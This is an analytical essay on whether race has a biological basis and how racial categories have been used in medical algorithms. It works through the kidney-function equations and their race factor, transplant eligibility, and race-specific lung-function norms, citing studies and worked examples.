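In September 2019, four scientists presented the Jena Declaration at the annual meeting of the German Zoological Society. They argued that human races are a product of racism, not its precondition. One of them, Martin Fischer, has pointed out that no known DNA variant is present in all Africans and absent in everyone else. The declaration contributed to a German debate about removing the word *Rasse* from the constitution, and the country's institute for evaluating medical treatments stopped translating the English "race" as *Rasse*.

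In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies advised geneticists not to use race as a stand-in for genetic variation. The National Academies' 2025 report extended the criticism to the rest of biomedical research, stating that there is "no genetic, or biological, basis for race". Its stronger argument is that genetic variation is continuous and a single racial category covers people with very diverse genes. It also cites the fact that humans are 99.9% identical in their DNA, but this proves little because groups could still differ in the remaining 0.1%. The committee also worried that calling race a social construct can make its effects sound imaginary.

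These statements refute racial naturalism but not Spencer, who agrees that races have no essences and no sharp boundaries. The 2025 wording clearly conflicts with his conclusion, and the disagreement is partly about how much a "biological basis" has to include.

The political challenge came in an executive order that President Trump signed on 27 March 2025. He accused the Smithsonian Institution, which runs the main US national museums, of a "divisive, race-centered ideology". One of his examples was a sculpture exhibition that he said promoted the view that race is "not a biological reality but a social construct" (Ballotpedia, *Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History*, 2025). He quoted the exhibition as stating that "Race is a human invention."

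The biologist Joseph Graves (2025), in *How Trump’s Executive Order Threatens Scientific Understanding of Health Inequities*, replied that what the president had called ideology was a scientific fact. Live Science's *Scientific consensus shows race is a human invention, not biological reality* made the same point. The passage about the exhibition contains no genetic argument against their view. It also conflicts with the government's own standard, since OMB still calls its racial categories socio-political constructs. Even if Spencer is right that some races are biological populations, the exhibition could still be right that societies have used race to maintain power.

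The campaign against the museums has since widened. In a 162-page document from July 2026, the White House accused museum leaders of "extreme political activism", according to Farfan's *Trump Accuses Smithsonian of “Anti-White Activism” in Draconian New Report* (2026). Later that month Trump ordered new signs or temporary exhibits outside the National Museum of American History, according to ABC News' *Trump ramps up attacks against Smithsonian in executive action* (2026). Truthdig's *How the Smithsonian Became the Latest Front in Trump’s Culture War* (2026) reported that by September the administration was planning warning signs at all 21 Smithsonian museums.

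### The dispute in medicine

Doctors had a version of this argument two decades earlier. In 2002 the geneticist Neil Risch and colleagues argued that the races on the US census matched the main genetic groups almost perfectly, and that medical researchers should keep using them. Esteban Burchard and colleagues made a similar case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2003. In the same issue, Richard Cooper, Jay Kaufman and Ryk Ward argued that nobody had shown that race was a useful way to organize genetic information about the causes of disease or the response to drugs.

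Both sides could accept that the clusters exist, but they disagreed about whether the clusters differ in genes that matter to health often enough to make race worth using. Spencer (2018) defends a revised version of Burchard's argument but cautions that the DNA used to identify the five populations has no known function, so a doctor can't infer from their existence whether they differ in any medically important gene.

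The evidence since then mostly favours Cooper's side. Kaplan and Fullerton (2022), in *Polygenic risk, population structure and ongoing difficulties with race in human genetics*, report that a great deal of research has found relatively few genetic variants that affect common diseases and plausibly differ by race. The best known are in a stretch of DNA linked to prostate cancer and in the gene *APOL1*, which is linked to kidney failure. Kaplan and Fullerton attribute racial gaps in health primarily to racism, marginalization and poverty.

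Spencer gives an example from his own life. An ultrasound showed a bright spot on the heart of the child he was expecting. Such spots can be a sign of an abnormal number of chromosomes, and the standard test for that carries a risk of miscarriage. The obstetrician advised against the test because the mother was Asian and the spots are common in Asian mothers' pregnancies.

Spencer found a study of 7,480 mothers in which 9 of the 309 pregnancies with a spot had a chromosome abnormality (2.9%), compared with 3 of the 83 among Asian mothers (3.6%). He concluded that race does matter to the calculation, though in the opposite direction from the doctor's reasoning. The numbers are too small to support that conclusion, since one fewer case among the Asian mothers would have lowered their rate to 2.4%, below the rate for everyone else. The risk also rises with the mother's age, and the study did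 not report the average age of the Asian mothers. Spencer lists age as a possible explanation, alongside genes and the lasting effects of diet, pollution or stress.

Race can be more useful for deciding where to search. The philosopher Ian Hacking defends recruiting African American bone-marrow donors for African American patients because they are more likely than white donors to match. Doctors then test the donor's tissue, so treatment doesn't depend on a guess from race. The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts warns that any medical use of racial categories supports belief in a biological hierarchy. That risk is real, but abandoning such recruitment would leave some patients without a donor.

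### How a social category can change the body

The anthropologist Clarence Gravlee argued in 2009 that it is misleading to say only that race isn't biology, because racial inequality has biological effects. Polluted air damages lungs, long-term stress raises blood pressure, and untreated illness gets worse. If a society exposes one group to more of these harms, its members' bodies will differ on average from other people's, whatever their genes.

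Gravlee and colleagues found some evidence of this in a study of 100 adults in Puerto Rico. They measured each person's skin pigment with an instrument and separately worked out which colour category local people would put them in. Blood pressure was related to the social category, in combination with income and education, but not to the pigment. If genes that tend to go with dark skin had been raising blood pressure, the pigment should have predicted it too. The study was small, so its evidence is only suggestive.

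Suppose groups A and B are genetically identical, but 50% of A and 10% of B live in damp homes. Suppose also that asthma affects 20% of people in damp homes and 10% of people in dry ones. The asthma rate is then 15% in A (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10) and 11% in B (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10). A model based only on group membership would correctly assign members of A a higher risk, even though the difference is not genetic. If the model also included whether each person's home is damp, group membership would not improve its predictions. If the city repaired A's homes until only 10% were damp, A's rate would fall to 11%, and a group-only model fitted before the repairs would overstate it by 4 percentage points.

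A socially constructed category can predict health, even without tracking any genetic cause. A genetic variant can also predict a trait without causing it. Any allele more common in Liverpool than in Paris would predict drinking more tea, but Kaplan and Fullerton point out that the prediction would fail within a family, since siblings mostly grow up with the same habits. Comparing siblings therefore helps check whether a genetic score reflects genes or surroundings. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, think that a socially constructed race can itself count as a cause.

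### What each view implies for an algorithm

None of these theories is enough to justify a race coefficient or to rule one out. They differ on what self-reported race is evidence of, so what a developer would still have to show to justify a coefficient depends on the theory.

| View | What the box is evidence of | What a developer would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Andreasen | Very little, because lineages cross the categories | That the lineages differ in the trait |
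| Hardimon | Visible features and where a person's ancestors came from | That anything beneath the skin differs |
| Spencer | The main source of a person's genome | That the populations differ in genes that affect the trait |
| Haslanger | How others see and treat the person | Which conditions affect the trait, and that they still hold |
| Jeffers | Treatment, and a shared culture | The same, including customs such as diet |
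| Appiah and Zack | A label, and no real race | That the label predicts the trait |
| Glasgow | Visible traits | That the traits, or people's reactions to them, matter |

Spencer's theory is the most favourable to a genetic reading of race, but it fits poorly with the usual race coefficient. Under the theory, race comes in degrees, so an input of 1 for Black and 0 for everyone else discards most of what race is. A developer who accepts the theory should prefer to measure ancestry.

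Haslanger's theory gives a reason to expect race to predict health wherever a hierarchy shapes living conditions, so it doesn't imply that race should be removed from a formula. But it supports using observed race rather than self-reported race as the input, and it implies that the coefficient should change as those conditions change.

Even if there are no races, that alone is not a reason to reject self-reported race as an input to an algorithm. Astrology is false, but star signs can predict school results, because children born just after the cut-off date for starting school are the oldest in their class. A school that knew its pupils' ages would not need their star signs to make this prediction.

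## What did race stand in for in the kidney-function equation?

For about two decades, most American laboratories estimated kidney function with equations that gave Black patients a higher result than other patients with the same blood test result. The equations corrected for a higher average level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, among Black people, and did not assume that they have better kidneys. Researchers adopted the correction without knowing why the level was higher.

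Doctors judge kidney function mainly by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute. In a healthy young adult, it is about 100 millilitres, adjusted to a standard body size. A rate below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, and patients whose rate falls to 20 can join the US transplant waiting list. To measure the rate directly, staff inject a substance that the kidneys remove and take timed samples over several hours. This is too slow and expensive for routine care, so laboratories estimate the rate from creatinine.

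Muscles produce creatinine at a fairly steady pace as they use creatine, a molecule that stores energy. The kidneys remove it, and when the blood level is stable, removal equals production. Roughly, then:

blood creatinine = production / filtration rate

A high creatinine level can therefore mean that the kidneys filter slowly or that the body makes a lot of creatinine. *How unmeasured muscle mass affects estimated GFR and diagnostic inaccuracy*, a study of 137 kidney transplant recipients, found that every extra 10 kg of lean tissue made the estimated filtration rate about 6 points too low. Women and older people have less muscle on average, so the equations use age and sex partly as rough guides to creatinine production. The equations also used race as a guide to production.

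### One patient, three equations

The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), a research group, published the best-known equation with a race factor in 2009:

GFR = 141 × min(S/k, 1)^a × max(S/k, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

S is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, k is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and a is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The min and max terms apply one exponent to creatinine below k and a steeper one above it.

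For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5, dividing the creatinine by 0.9 gives 3.89, so the min term is 1 and the max term is 3.89^−1.209, or 0.1936. The age term is 0.993^55, or 0.6795. His estimated rate is 141 × 0.1936 × 0.6795 = 18.5, which is low enough to qualify him for the transplant list. If he is Black, the equation multiplies this rate by 1.159, giving 21.5, which is too high to qualify.

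In 2021 CKD-EPI fitted the equation again to the same data, leaving race out:

GFR = 142 × min(S/k, 1)^a × max(S/k, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

Here a is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. The man's estimate is now 142 × 0.1960 × 0.7103 = 19.8, whatever his race. The table also includes the older MDRD equation, which multiplied Black patients' results by 1.212. It is named after the study of diet and kidney disease that produced it in 1999.

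| Equation | His estimate if not Black | His estimate if Black | Creatinine at which he reaches 20 if not Black | The same if Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD | 18.3 | 22.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| CKD-EPI 2009 | 18.5 | 21.5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| CKD-EPI 2021 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The 2021 result lies between the two 2009 results because the new equation is a compromise. Black people made up 31.5% of the participants, and weighting 18.5 and 21.5 in that proportion gives an average of 19.5. The new equation doesn't use race as an input, but its results still depend on the racial make-up of the study. With fewer Black participants, it would have given everyone a lower estimate.

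Under the 2009 equation, a man who ticked both Black and White would get 18.5 or 21.5, depending on how the hospital coded him.

### Is the difference due to muscle?

The factor came from fitting the equation to data. The usual explanation for it, that Black Americans have more muscle, was an interpretation of that result.

Some good evidence supports this explanation. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) cites a national survey in which muscle mass averaged 11% higher in Black than in White Americans. It also describes a French study in which adjusting for lower-back muscle, measured on CT scans, removed almost all of the difference in creatinine between Black and White participants. However, the sample was modest, and Black men had 24% more creatinine than White men but only 12% more muscle area.

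*Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* (Hsu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports the most detailed test. The researchers used direct measurements of filtration in 1,248 American adults with chronic kidney disease, 458 of whom identified as Black. In a basic model, Black participants' measured filtration was 12.8% higher than that of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. The researchers then added height, lean mass, a measure of how tissue conducts electricity, and the amount of creatinine passed in urine over 24 hours. In their final model, which combined several of these, the difference fell only to 8.7%.

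Such results do not refute the muscle explanation, though critics of the factor often treat them as if they do. Williams points out that electrical measurements of muscle are inaccurate, and adjusting for a poorly measured variable removes only part of its effect. The urine result probably has the same limitation. If the kidneys remove nearly all the creatinine that leaves the body, anyone who knew a patient's blood level and exact urinary output could calculate filtration almost perfectly, and race would add almost nothing. Yet adjusting for urinary output alone reduced the coefficient only to 10.7%, probably because a single day's urine collection, not taken on the day of the filtration test, is a noisy measurement.

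The group averages are more informative because individual errors largely cancel out. Black participants excreted 1,470 mg of creatinine a day on average, 11% more than the 1,325 mg excreted by the others. Their blood creatinine was 10.7% higher at the same age, sex and measured filtration, so higher production seems to account for nearly the whole difference. But their lean mass was only 6% higher, so muscle could explain perhaps half of the extra production.

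Another analysis of the same cohort found that muscle mattered much more. According to *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity*, a 2021 British study, including body composition cut the race correction from 20% to 3.3%. The answer evidently depends on which body measurements researchers use and how they build the model.

Patients on dialysis provide another test, because their own kidneys remove little or no creatinine. *The Metabolism of Creatinine and Its Usefulness to Evaluate Kidney Function*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which Black dialysis patients had higher creatinine than White ones, even after adjustment for the water inside their cells, a proxy for muscle mass. Asian patients' levels were almost as high as Black patients'. Yet the equations had no factor for Asian patients, and few people would attribute their high creatinine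 to unusually large muscles.

Diet and poverty are weaker explanations. Eating a lot of meat raises creatinine, but Black participants in Hsu and colleagues' study reported eating slightly less protein than others. Poverty and its effects on health could also have been responsible, but Williams reports that adjusting for social conditions barely changed the race coefficient in either this cohort or the MDRD study. Unequal conditions may well damage Black patients' kidneys, but that would not explain higher creatinine at the same level of kidney function.

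### Ancestry and the GATM gene

Hsu and colleagues also tested whether genetic ancestry could replace race. They fitted equations to two thirds of their participants and checked them on the rest. These were the results for Black participants:

| Inputs, besides age and sex | Median underestimate of filtration | Estimates within 10% of the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 4.0 | 31% |
| Creatinine and self-reported race | 1.1 | 42% |
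| Creatinine and percentage of African ancestry | 1.3 | 42% |
| Cystatin C | 0.3 | 41% |

Replacing race with ancestry in the equation gave similar results, as expected in a sample of Black and non-Black Americans, where the two nearly coincide. This doesn't show whether the difference between the groups comes from genes or from something else associated with being Black in America.

Data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, separate the two better. Williams writes that adjusting for African ancestry removed most of the association between Black ethnicity and creatinine, while adjusting for ethnicity left the association between ancestry and creatinine essentially unchanged. If the cause were how people are treated or how they live as members of a racial group, ethnicity should have predicted creatinine better than it did after the adjustment for ancestry.

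Sharma, Astore and colleagues (2025) identified a specific genetic candidate in *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene*. They searched for variants associated with creatinine in the genomes of 18,979 participants in the All of Us research programme who had mixed African and European ancestry and no diagnosed kidney disease. The strongest signal was next to *GATM*, a gene for an enzyme that the body uses to make creatine. The main variant has a frequency of 41% in people of African ancestry and 0.1% in Europeans. Related variants in the same stretch of DNA are associated with higher activity of the gene, which could plausibly raise creatinine by producing more of the enzyme and therefore more creatine.

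The researchers also looked at which segments of each person's DNA came from African ancestors. People with an African segment at the *GATM* location had higher creatinine. Living conditions can't easily explain that pattern, because they might vary with a person's overall ancestry but are unlikely to vary with the ancestry of one short stretch of chromosome 15.

It is less certain how much of the racial difference these variants explain. Sharma and colleagues combined ten variants, most of them elsewhere in the genome, into a score. Adjusting for it reduced the association between African ancestry and creatinine from 0.09 to 0.01, a reduction they describe as complete. However, they built and tested the score in the same people, which tends to exaggerate its performance. They also favoured variants whose frequencies differ most between Africans and Europeans, so the score partly measures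 ancestry itself and would have weakened the association even if some of its variants had no effect on creatinine. And they had no direct measurements of filtration.

Their published figures allow a rough check. For each of the three strongest independent variants, multiplying the frequency difference between African and European populations by two copies per person and by the effect per copy gives the expected difference in creatinine. The three add up to 0.16 standard deviations, or 4% if creatinine's standard deviation is about 25% of its average. Hsu and colleagues found a difference of 10.7%. *GATM* probably explains part of that difference, and muscle another part. A study that measured muscle, these variants and filtration in the same people could show whether they explain all of it.

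As with the Duffy variant, race is a poor substitute for a genetic test. About a third of people with African ancestry carry no copy of the main *GATM* variant, but the race factor treated them the same as people with two copies. Sharma and colleagues propose using individual genetic scores in future equations instead. Their score would need testing in new people whose kidney filtration has been measured before any clinic relied on it.

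### A marker that needs no race factor

Cystatin C is a small protein that cells throughout the body release and the kidneys filter. Its level depends much less on muscle than creatinine's does. In Hsu and colleagues' data, cystatin C differed by 0.03% between Black participants and others of the same age, sex and measured filtration. Adding race or ancestry to an equation based on cystatin C did not meaningfully improve it.

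Hsu and colleagues opposed simply deleting race from creatinine equations, because that would make estimates for Black patients less accurate. They also thought that switching to cystatin C would avoid the problem, a conclusion that public debate often separated from the first. The obstacles they named were practical, such as the cost of the test and differences in calibration between laboratories.

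*Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) pooled 12 studies with 44,721 patients, six of which compared Black and non-Black people. Equations based on cystatin C alone had an average error of less than one point in both groups, and about 85% of estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured rate. With creatinine equations, 83% of estimates for Black patients and 87% for non-Black patients were that close. Equations using both markers were more accurate overall, but still less accurate for Black patients (88%) than for non-Black patients (92%).

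The review is less helpful on whether creatinine equations overestimate or underestimate filtration in Black patients. It states that they generally overestimate it, but its pooled figure is an underestimate of 2.1 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. That figure averages equations with the race factor, which tend to run high, and equations without it, which tend to run low, so it doesn't describe either kind.

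Even a good equation gives imprecise estimates for individuals. If an estimate of 20 is within 30% of the true rate, the true rate is between 15 and 29, and roughly one estimate in seven is further off than that. The race factor moved the 55-year-old man's estimate by 3 points, which is small compared with this uncertainty but mattered because the transplant list has a sharp cut-off.

### Time to a transplant

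Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, calculated how much the factor delayed eligibility. They followed 1,616 Black adults with kidney disease from the cohort that Hsu and colleagues used, and applied the 2009 equation to each year's blood test with and without the factor. During the study, 462 people fell below 20 with the factor and 589 without it. The median time to fall below 20 was 1.9 years longer with the factor (13.9 years versus 12.0).

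The delay depends on how fast a patient's kidneys are failing. With the factor, a Black patient's estimate reaches 20 only when the unadjusted estimate has fallen to 20/1.159, or 17.3. Falling from 20 to 17.3 takes 1.8 years for someone who loses 1.5 points a year and about six months for someone who loses 5.

Whether the delay was an injustice depends partly on which estimate was closer to the truth, and the study's evidence is mixed. Among Black participants whose measured rate was between 15 and 45, the equation was 3.1 points too high on average with the race factor and 1.7 points too low without it. That favours removing the factor, but selecting people with low measured rates includes some whose measurement was low by chance, which makes any estimate look too high. The cystatin C equation, which does not use race, was 5.6 points too high in the same people.

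Cystatin C estimates put 448 people below the eligibility cutoff of 20, close to the 462 with the race factor and far from the 589 without it. If cystatin C is the better guide, the factor wrongly delayed fewer people than the 1.9 years suggests, but the delay was mostly an error if the direct measurements in the low range are more accurate. The data can't show which is more accurate, and it would be a mistake to treat the 1.9 years as time that every Black patient lost.

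The network that runs the US transplant list has required race-free estimates since July 2022. In January 2023 it began requiring hospitals to find Black patients on the list whose waiting time had started late because of the factor, and to backdate it. If the 55-year-old man had a creatinine of 3.5 on file from two years before he joined, the 2021 equation's estimate of 19.8 could move the start of his waiting time back to the date of that test. Waiting time also runs from the start of dialysis, so the correction matters most for patients who could have joined the list before they needed dialysis.

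### The case for keeping race

Williams argues that removing race from the equation was a mistake. He holds that patients with the same filtration rate should get the same treatment, even if their creatinine levels differ. If Black patients have higher creatinine at the same rate, an equation that ignores this will on average underestimate their kidney function and overestimate everyone else's. He adds that whether race is biological or social makes no difference to the statistics, so long as including it improves the estimate.

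The test data support him on accuracy. The 2009 equation overestimated filtration by a median of 3.7 points in Black people and 0.5 in others. The 2021 equation underestimates it by 3.6 in Black people and overestimates it by 3.9 in others, so the gap between the groups grew from about 3 points to more than 7.

Small shifts near a cut-off affect many people. Williams cites a projection that, under the new equation, 5.51 million non-Black American adults would no longer be diagnosed with chronic kidney disease and another 4.59 million would move to a milder stage. Among Black adults, 434,000 would be newly diagnosed and 584,000 would move to a more severe stage. Some of the reclassified non-Black patients could receive drug doses that their kidneys can't clear. In a Swedish study, 45% of the people whom the new equation moved out of moderate kidney disease had high blood pressure, compared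 with 50% of those who stayed in it and 25% of people in the healthier category. Williams would prefer separate equations for Black and non-Black patients.

He also argues, less convincingly, that the 2021 equation diagnoses healthy people with kidney disease. His evidence is that among US veterans with moderate or worse kidney disease, Black patients had a lower rate of kidney failure when the 2021 equation defined the group than when the 2009 equation did. But a wider definition always adds mostly mild cases, so the average risk would fall even if every new diagnosis were correct.

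Defenders of the change can point out that large errors are now about equally common among Black people and others. In the same test data, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured rate rose from 85% to 87% for Black people and fell from 89.5% to 86.5% for others. Yan and colleagues add that creatinine equations are generally off by at least as much as the race term changes the estimate. Williams replies that random error averages out over repeated tests while bias does not. Laboratory noise does average out, but a muscular patient's estimate will be too low every time, with or without a race term.

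People also disagree about what the number is for. According to a study that Williams cites, Black patients with an estimate of 60 on the 2009 equation had 2.8 times the risk of kidney failure of other patients with the same estimate. On the 2021 equation, the ratio was 1.3. Black patients and other patients with the same result on the new equation therefore have more similar risks, even though their actual filtration differs more. I.M. Matters (2022), a magazine for American internists, reported that researchers who studied kidney failure and death supported the 2021 equation for laboratories because it "discriminates risk well within each racial group", though they thought that adding cystatin C might be preferable.

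Part of the extra risk comes from the *APOL1* gene, since about 13% of Black Americans carry two copies of its risk variants. The 2021 equation underestimates filtration for these patients, which happens to offset their higher risk, but it also underestimates filtration for the other 87%. Drug doses depend on filtration, so for setting them Williams has the stronger argument about creatinine. His case for keeping race is much weaker wherever a hospital can measure cystatin C.

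### How race performs as a proxy

In this equation, race stood in for the rate at which a patient's body makes creatinine, but it tracks that rate poorly in individuals. In Hsu and colleagues' sample, lean mass averaged 3.7 kg more in Black participants than in the others (62.3 kg versus 58.6 kg), while the standard deviation within each group was about 15 kg. The equation's race adjustment raised estimated kidney function by the same 15.9% for a slight Black woman and a heavily built Black man.

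When creatinine was the only blood marker, adding race to the equation made it more accurate for Black participants. The share with an estimate within 10% of the true value rose from 31% to 42%, which benefits patients. Adding race brought no such benefit when cystatin C replaced creatinine.

The factor's clearest failure was its instability. It shrank from 21.2% in the MDRD equation to 15.9% in the 2009 equation and 12.8% in Hsu and colleagues' cohort, all in the United States. Abroad, it often made estimates much worse. Umeukeje, Koonce and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, found 12 studies, half of them from Africa, that compared estimates with and without the factor against measured filtration in Black adults. In most of them, removing the factor improved the estimates. The table gives the average error of the 2009 equation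 in some of these studies, where a plus sign means the estimate was too high.

| Participants | Error with the factor | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled US studies | 0 | −4.0 |
| US study, people without HIV | +5.1 | −8.2 |
| US study, people with HIV | +9.1 | −3.9 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ivory Coast | +13.3 | 0.0 |
| British hospital patients | +20.0 | +7.0 |
| South Africans of mixed race | +20.3 | +7.9 |

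The perfect score in the first row doesn't independently support the factor, because CKD-EPI chose the factor to fit those same 2,601 Black participants. The Congolese and Ivorian result is more informative, because the equation worked best there without the factor.

Williams explains the African results by body size. Average lean mass was 47.5 kg in a Ghanaian sample and 46.8 kg in a South African one, compared with 58.6 kg among Black Americans. On this account, muscle can still explain the race factor, but the factor describes the bodies of Black Americans in a particular period, not Black people in general. A Ghanaian who moved to Chicago and ticked "Black" would have received a correction for muscle he might not have.

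The African data also complicate the genetic explanation. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (2025) reports that Black participants in a South African cohort had slightly lower creatinine than White participants (0.72 against 0.76), although their kidneys cleared it at about the same rate. If the *GATM* variants are as common there as in other African populations, they should raise creatinine. Smaller muscles or a different diet may outweigh this effect, or the effect may be smaller than the American data suggest.

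## What does a separate lung-function norm for each race assume?

Race helped to interpret a blood chemical in the kidney equation, but in lung tests it has helped to define what counts as normal. Black Americans have smaller lung volumes, on average, than White Americans of the same age, sex and height, and many laboratories have therefore compared Black patients' results with a lower norm. This assumes that the whole difference is harmless. If polluted air, childhood infections or dusty work caused part of it, the lower norm treats some of the damage as normal.

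### One breath, two norms

In spirometry, a person takes a full breath and blows as hard as possible into a machine. The machine records the forced vital capacity (FVC), all the air the person can blow out, and the FEV1, the volume that comes out in the first second. Tall people have bigger lungs and everyone loses capacity with age, so laboratories use a reference equation to predict the volume for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and sometimes race. They report the measured volume as a percentage of the predicted one, or as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the two. Doctors usually consider 80–120% of the predicted volume normal, but many instead use the volume that only 5% of healthy people fall below as the cut-off.

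Gaffney, Woolhandler and Himmelstein give the example of a 40-year-old man, six feet tall, with an FEV1 of 3.5 litres. By one common equation, this is 91% of the predicted volume if he is Black, which is normal, and 78% if he is White, which is low. The equation's norm for a man of his age and height must therefore be about 3.85 litres if he is Black and 4.49 litres if he is White.

The choice of norm can affect his income and career. The US Department of Veterans Affairs gives a veteran with service-related lung disease a 10% disability rating, worth about $2,000 a year in 2023, for an FEV1 of 71–80% of the predicted volume. If his other results were normal, he would qualify under the higher norm, which puts him at 78%, but not under the lower one, which puts him at 91%. A US standard for firefighters excludes anyone who has had asthma and scores below 90%. If he had a history of asthma,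 he could join the fire service only under the lower norm.

### How the norms developed

John Hutchinson, a British doctor who worked for a life insurance company, established the use of the spirometer in the 1840s and sorted his measurements largely by occupation. Samuel Cartwright, a pro-slavery doctor in the American South, sorted his by race and claimed that Black people had a "deficiency" of 20%. After the Civil War, Benjamin Gould reported that Black Union soldiers had 4–12% less lung capacity than White ones. The American Thoracic Society's official statement, *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Bhakta, Bime and colleagues, 2023), points out that Gould did not account for the soldiers' living conditions. Those who had been enslaved had eaten worse, lived in more crowded camps and caught more tuberculosis.

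The argument over whether exposure explains racial differences in lung function is more than a century old. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential insurance company, cited small lungs as proof that Black people were physically inferior. The Black scholar Kelly Miller replied that social conditions, especially in crowded cities, affected Black people's lungs.

The modern correction began with a 1974 study of asbestos workers in Louisiana. Charles Rossiter and Hans Weill proposed a factor of 1.132, which lowers the White norm by about 12%, and attributed the difference to body build. Four years later, the US workplace safety agency adopted a 15% adjustment for Black workers in its cotton-dust standard. It wanted to avoid "inadvertently fostering discrimination in hiring practices", although it acknowledged other data that suggested a difference of only 8%. An adjustment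 that is too large protects applicants from rejection, but it can also hide early lung damage in those who are hired.

Clinics were slower to adopt the practice. In a 1990 survey of 181 laboratories in the United States and Canada, 53% made no ethnic correction. The American and European lung societies began recommending race-specific equations in 2005. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, published separate norms for White, African American, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people, and an average of the four for everyone else. In 2022 it published GLI Global, an equation with one race-averaged norm for all patients. The American Thoracic Society recommended GLI Global in 2023, though not unanimously, and hospitals including Mass General Brigham have since switched to it.

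The new equation doesn't use a patient's race, but the researchers needed racial labels to give each of the four groups equal weight. Bhakta and colleagues therefore call it a "race composite". Adibi and Sadatsafavi explain that the labels, which came with the 2012 data, have serious flaws. Some participants identified their own race, while investigators classified others and, at certain sites, put everyone in the same category. All the data for the African American norm came from the United States, so that norm, like the kidney factor, may be a poor fit for Black people elsewhere. The GLI researchers maintain that the weights make very little difference to the averaged equation.

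Race labels can also be wrong in the clinic. At the hospital studied in *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, patients reported their race or a technician inferred it. With separate norms, a technician's inference could have changed the 40-year-old man's predicted volume by 0.64 litres.

### How much of the gap is damage?

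Adibi and Sadatsafavi split a person's lung function into two parts:

observed function = ideal function − deficit from exposure

Ideal function is what the person would have had without harmful exposures, such as pollution, dangerous work and the effects of poverty. Nobody avoids all of these, so everyone has some deficit. What matters for the norm is how much of the gap between two groups comes from a difference in their deficits:

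share due to exposure = (Black deficit − White deficit) / (White average − Black average)

Suppose that, at a certain age and height, the ideal volume averages 4.7 litres for White men and 4.5 litres for Black men. Suppose also that exposure has reduced actual volume by an average of 0.2 litres in White men and 0.6 litres in Black men. The observed averages are then 4.5 and 3.9 litres. The difference in exposure accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6 litres between them, or 67%. If Black men had lived in the same conditions as White men, their average would have been 4.3 litres.

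Nobody can observe ideal function, but the formula can also be used in reverse, to find the assumption about exposure that corresponds to any norm between the Black and White ones. Using data on 2,089 Black adults from a US health survey from 2007 to 2012, Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated that GLI Global moves the norm 62% of the way from the 2012 Black value to the White one. Using GLI Global therefore has the same effect as assuming that exposure causes 62% of the Black–White gap in FEV1. For Asian adults, the figure is 39%.

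The table applies several assumptions to the 40-year-old Black man with an FEV1 of 3.5 litres. It uses the two norms from the earlier example, so the middle rows are only illustrative.

| Assumed share of the gap due to exposure | His norm in litres | His score |
|---|---|---|
| None (separate Black norm) | 3.85 | 91% |
| 26.3% | 4.01 | 87% |
| 62% (like the race-averaged norm) | 4.24 | 82% |
| All of it (White norm for everyone) | 4.49 | 78% |

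The 62% results from giving four groups equal weight and isn't a finding about lungs. If the norms for the four groups were 4.5, 3.9, 4.5 and 4.1 litres, their average would be 4.25, which is 58% of the way from the lowest to the highest. Leaving out the group with 4.1 would raise the average to 4.3, or 67% of the way, and so would raise the implied share of damage without any change in exposure.

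The 26.3% in the table is an empirical estimate of the share of the Black–White gap that social determinants of health explain. Adibi, Sadatsafavi and colleagues published it in 2025, using data from the same US survey. For the Asian–White gap, they found 6.6%. By these estimates, the race-averaged norm overcorrects for both groups, and the separate norms, which assume 0%, undercorrect.

That conclusion depends on whether the survey measured the exposures that matter. In the example above, exposure caused 0.4 litres of the gap. If 0.16 litres of that came through things a survey can record, such as current income and smoking, and 0.24 litres came from the air people breathed as children, the estimated share of the gap due to exposure would be 27%, when the true share was 67%. Cooper and Stanojevic (2024), in *Is lung function in a race against time?*, attribute group differences in lung function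 to many exposures over the life course, most of which can't be reconstructed from a survey of adults. The estimate could also be too high, if the social measures pick up some bodily difference that exposure didn't cause. But missing exposures seem the bigger problem, so 26.3% is probably a low estimate, though we can't assume that exposure caused all of the gap the survey left unexplained.

Using a White norm for everyone would instead assume that Black and White people have the same ideal lung function, and it would still count the White participants' deficits as normal. Researchers fitted all these equations to people who met a limited definition of healthy, such as non-smokers with no diagnosed lung disease, and many such people have breathed dirty air for decades.

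### Could ancestry explain the rest?

*Genetic ancestry in lung-function predictions* (Kumar et al., 2010) is the best-known test of whether genetic ancestry predicts lung function better than race does. Kumar and colleagues estimated the percentage of African ancestry in 777 people who identified as African American, then repeated the analysis in two other groups, of 813 and 579. In all three groups, people with more African ancestry had lower FEV1 and FVC. Adding ancestry to the usual inputs improved the model's fit. In two further studies of people with asthma, adding ancestry changed the severity category of 4–5% of participants.

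*Mapping asthma-associated variants in admixed populations* describes a similar study by Ortega and colleagues, in which each extra percentage point of African ancestry was associated with 8.9 ml less FEV1 and 11.8 ml less FVC. At that rate, two men with 60% and 95% African ancestry would differ by about 0.3 litres in expected FEV1, yet a separate Black norm is the same for both.

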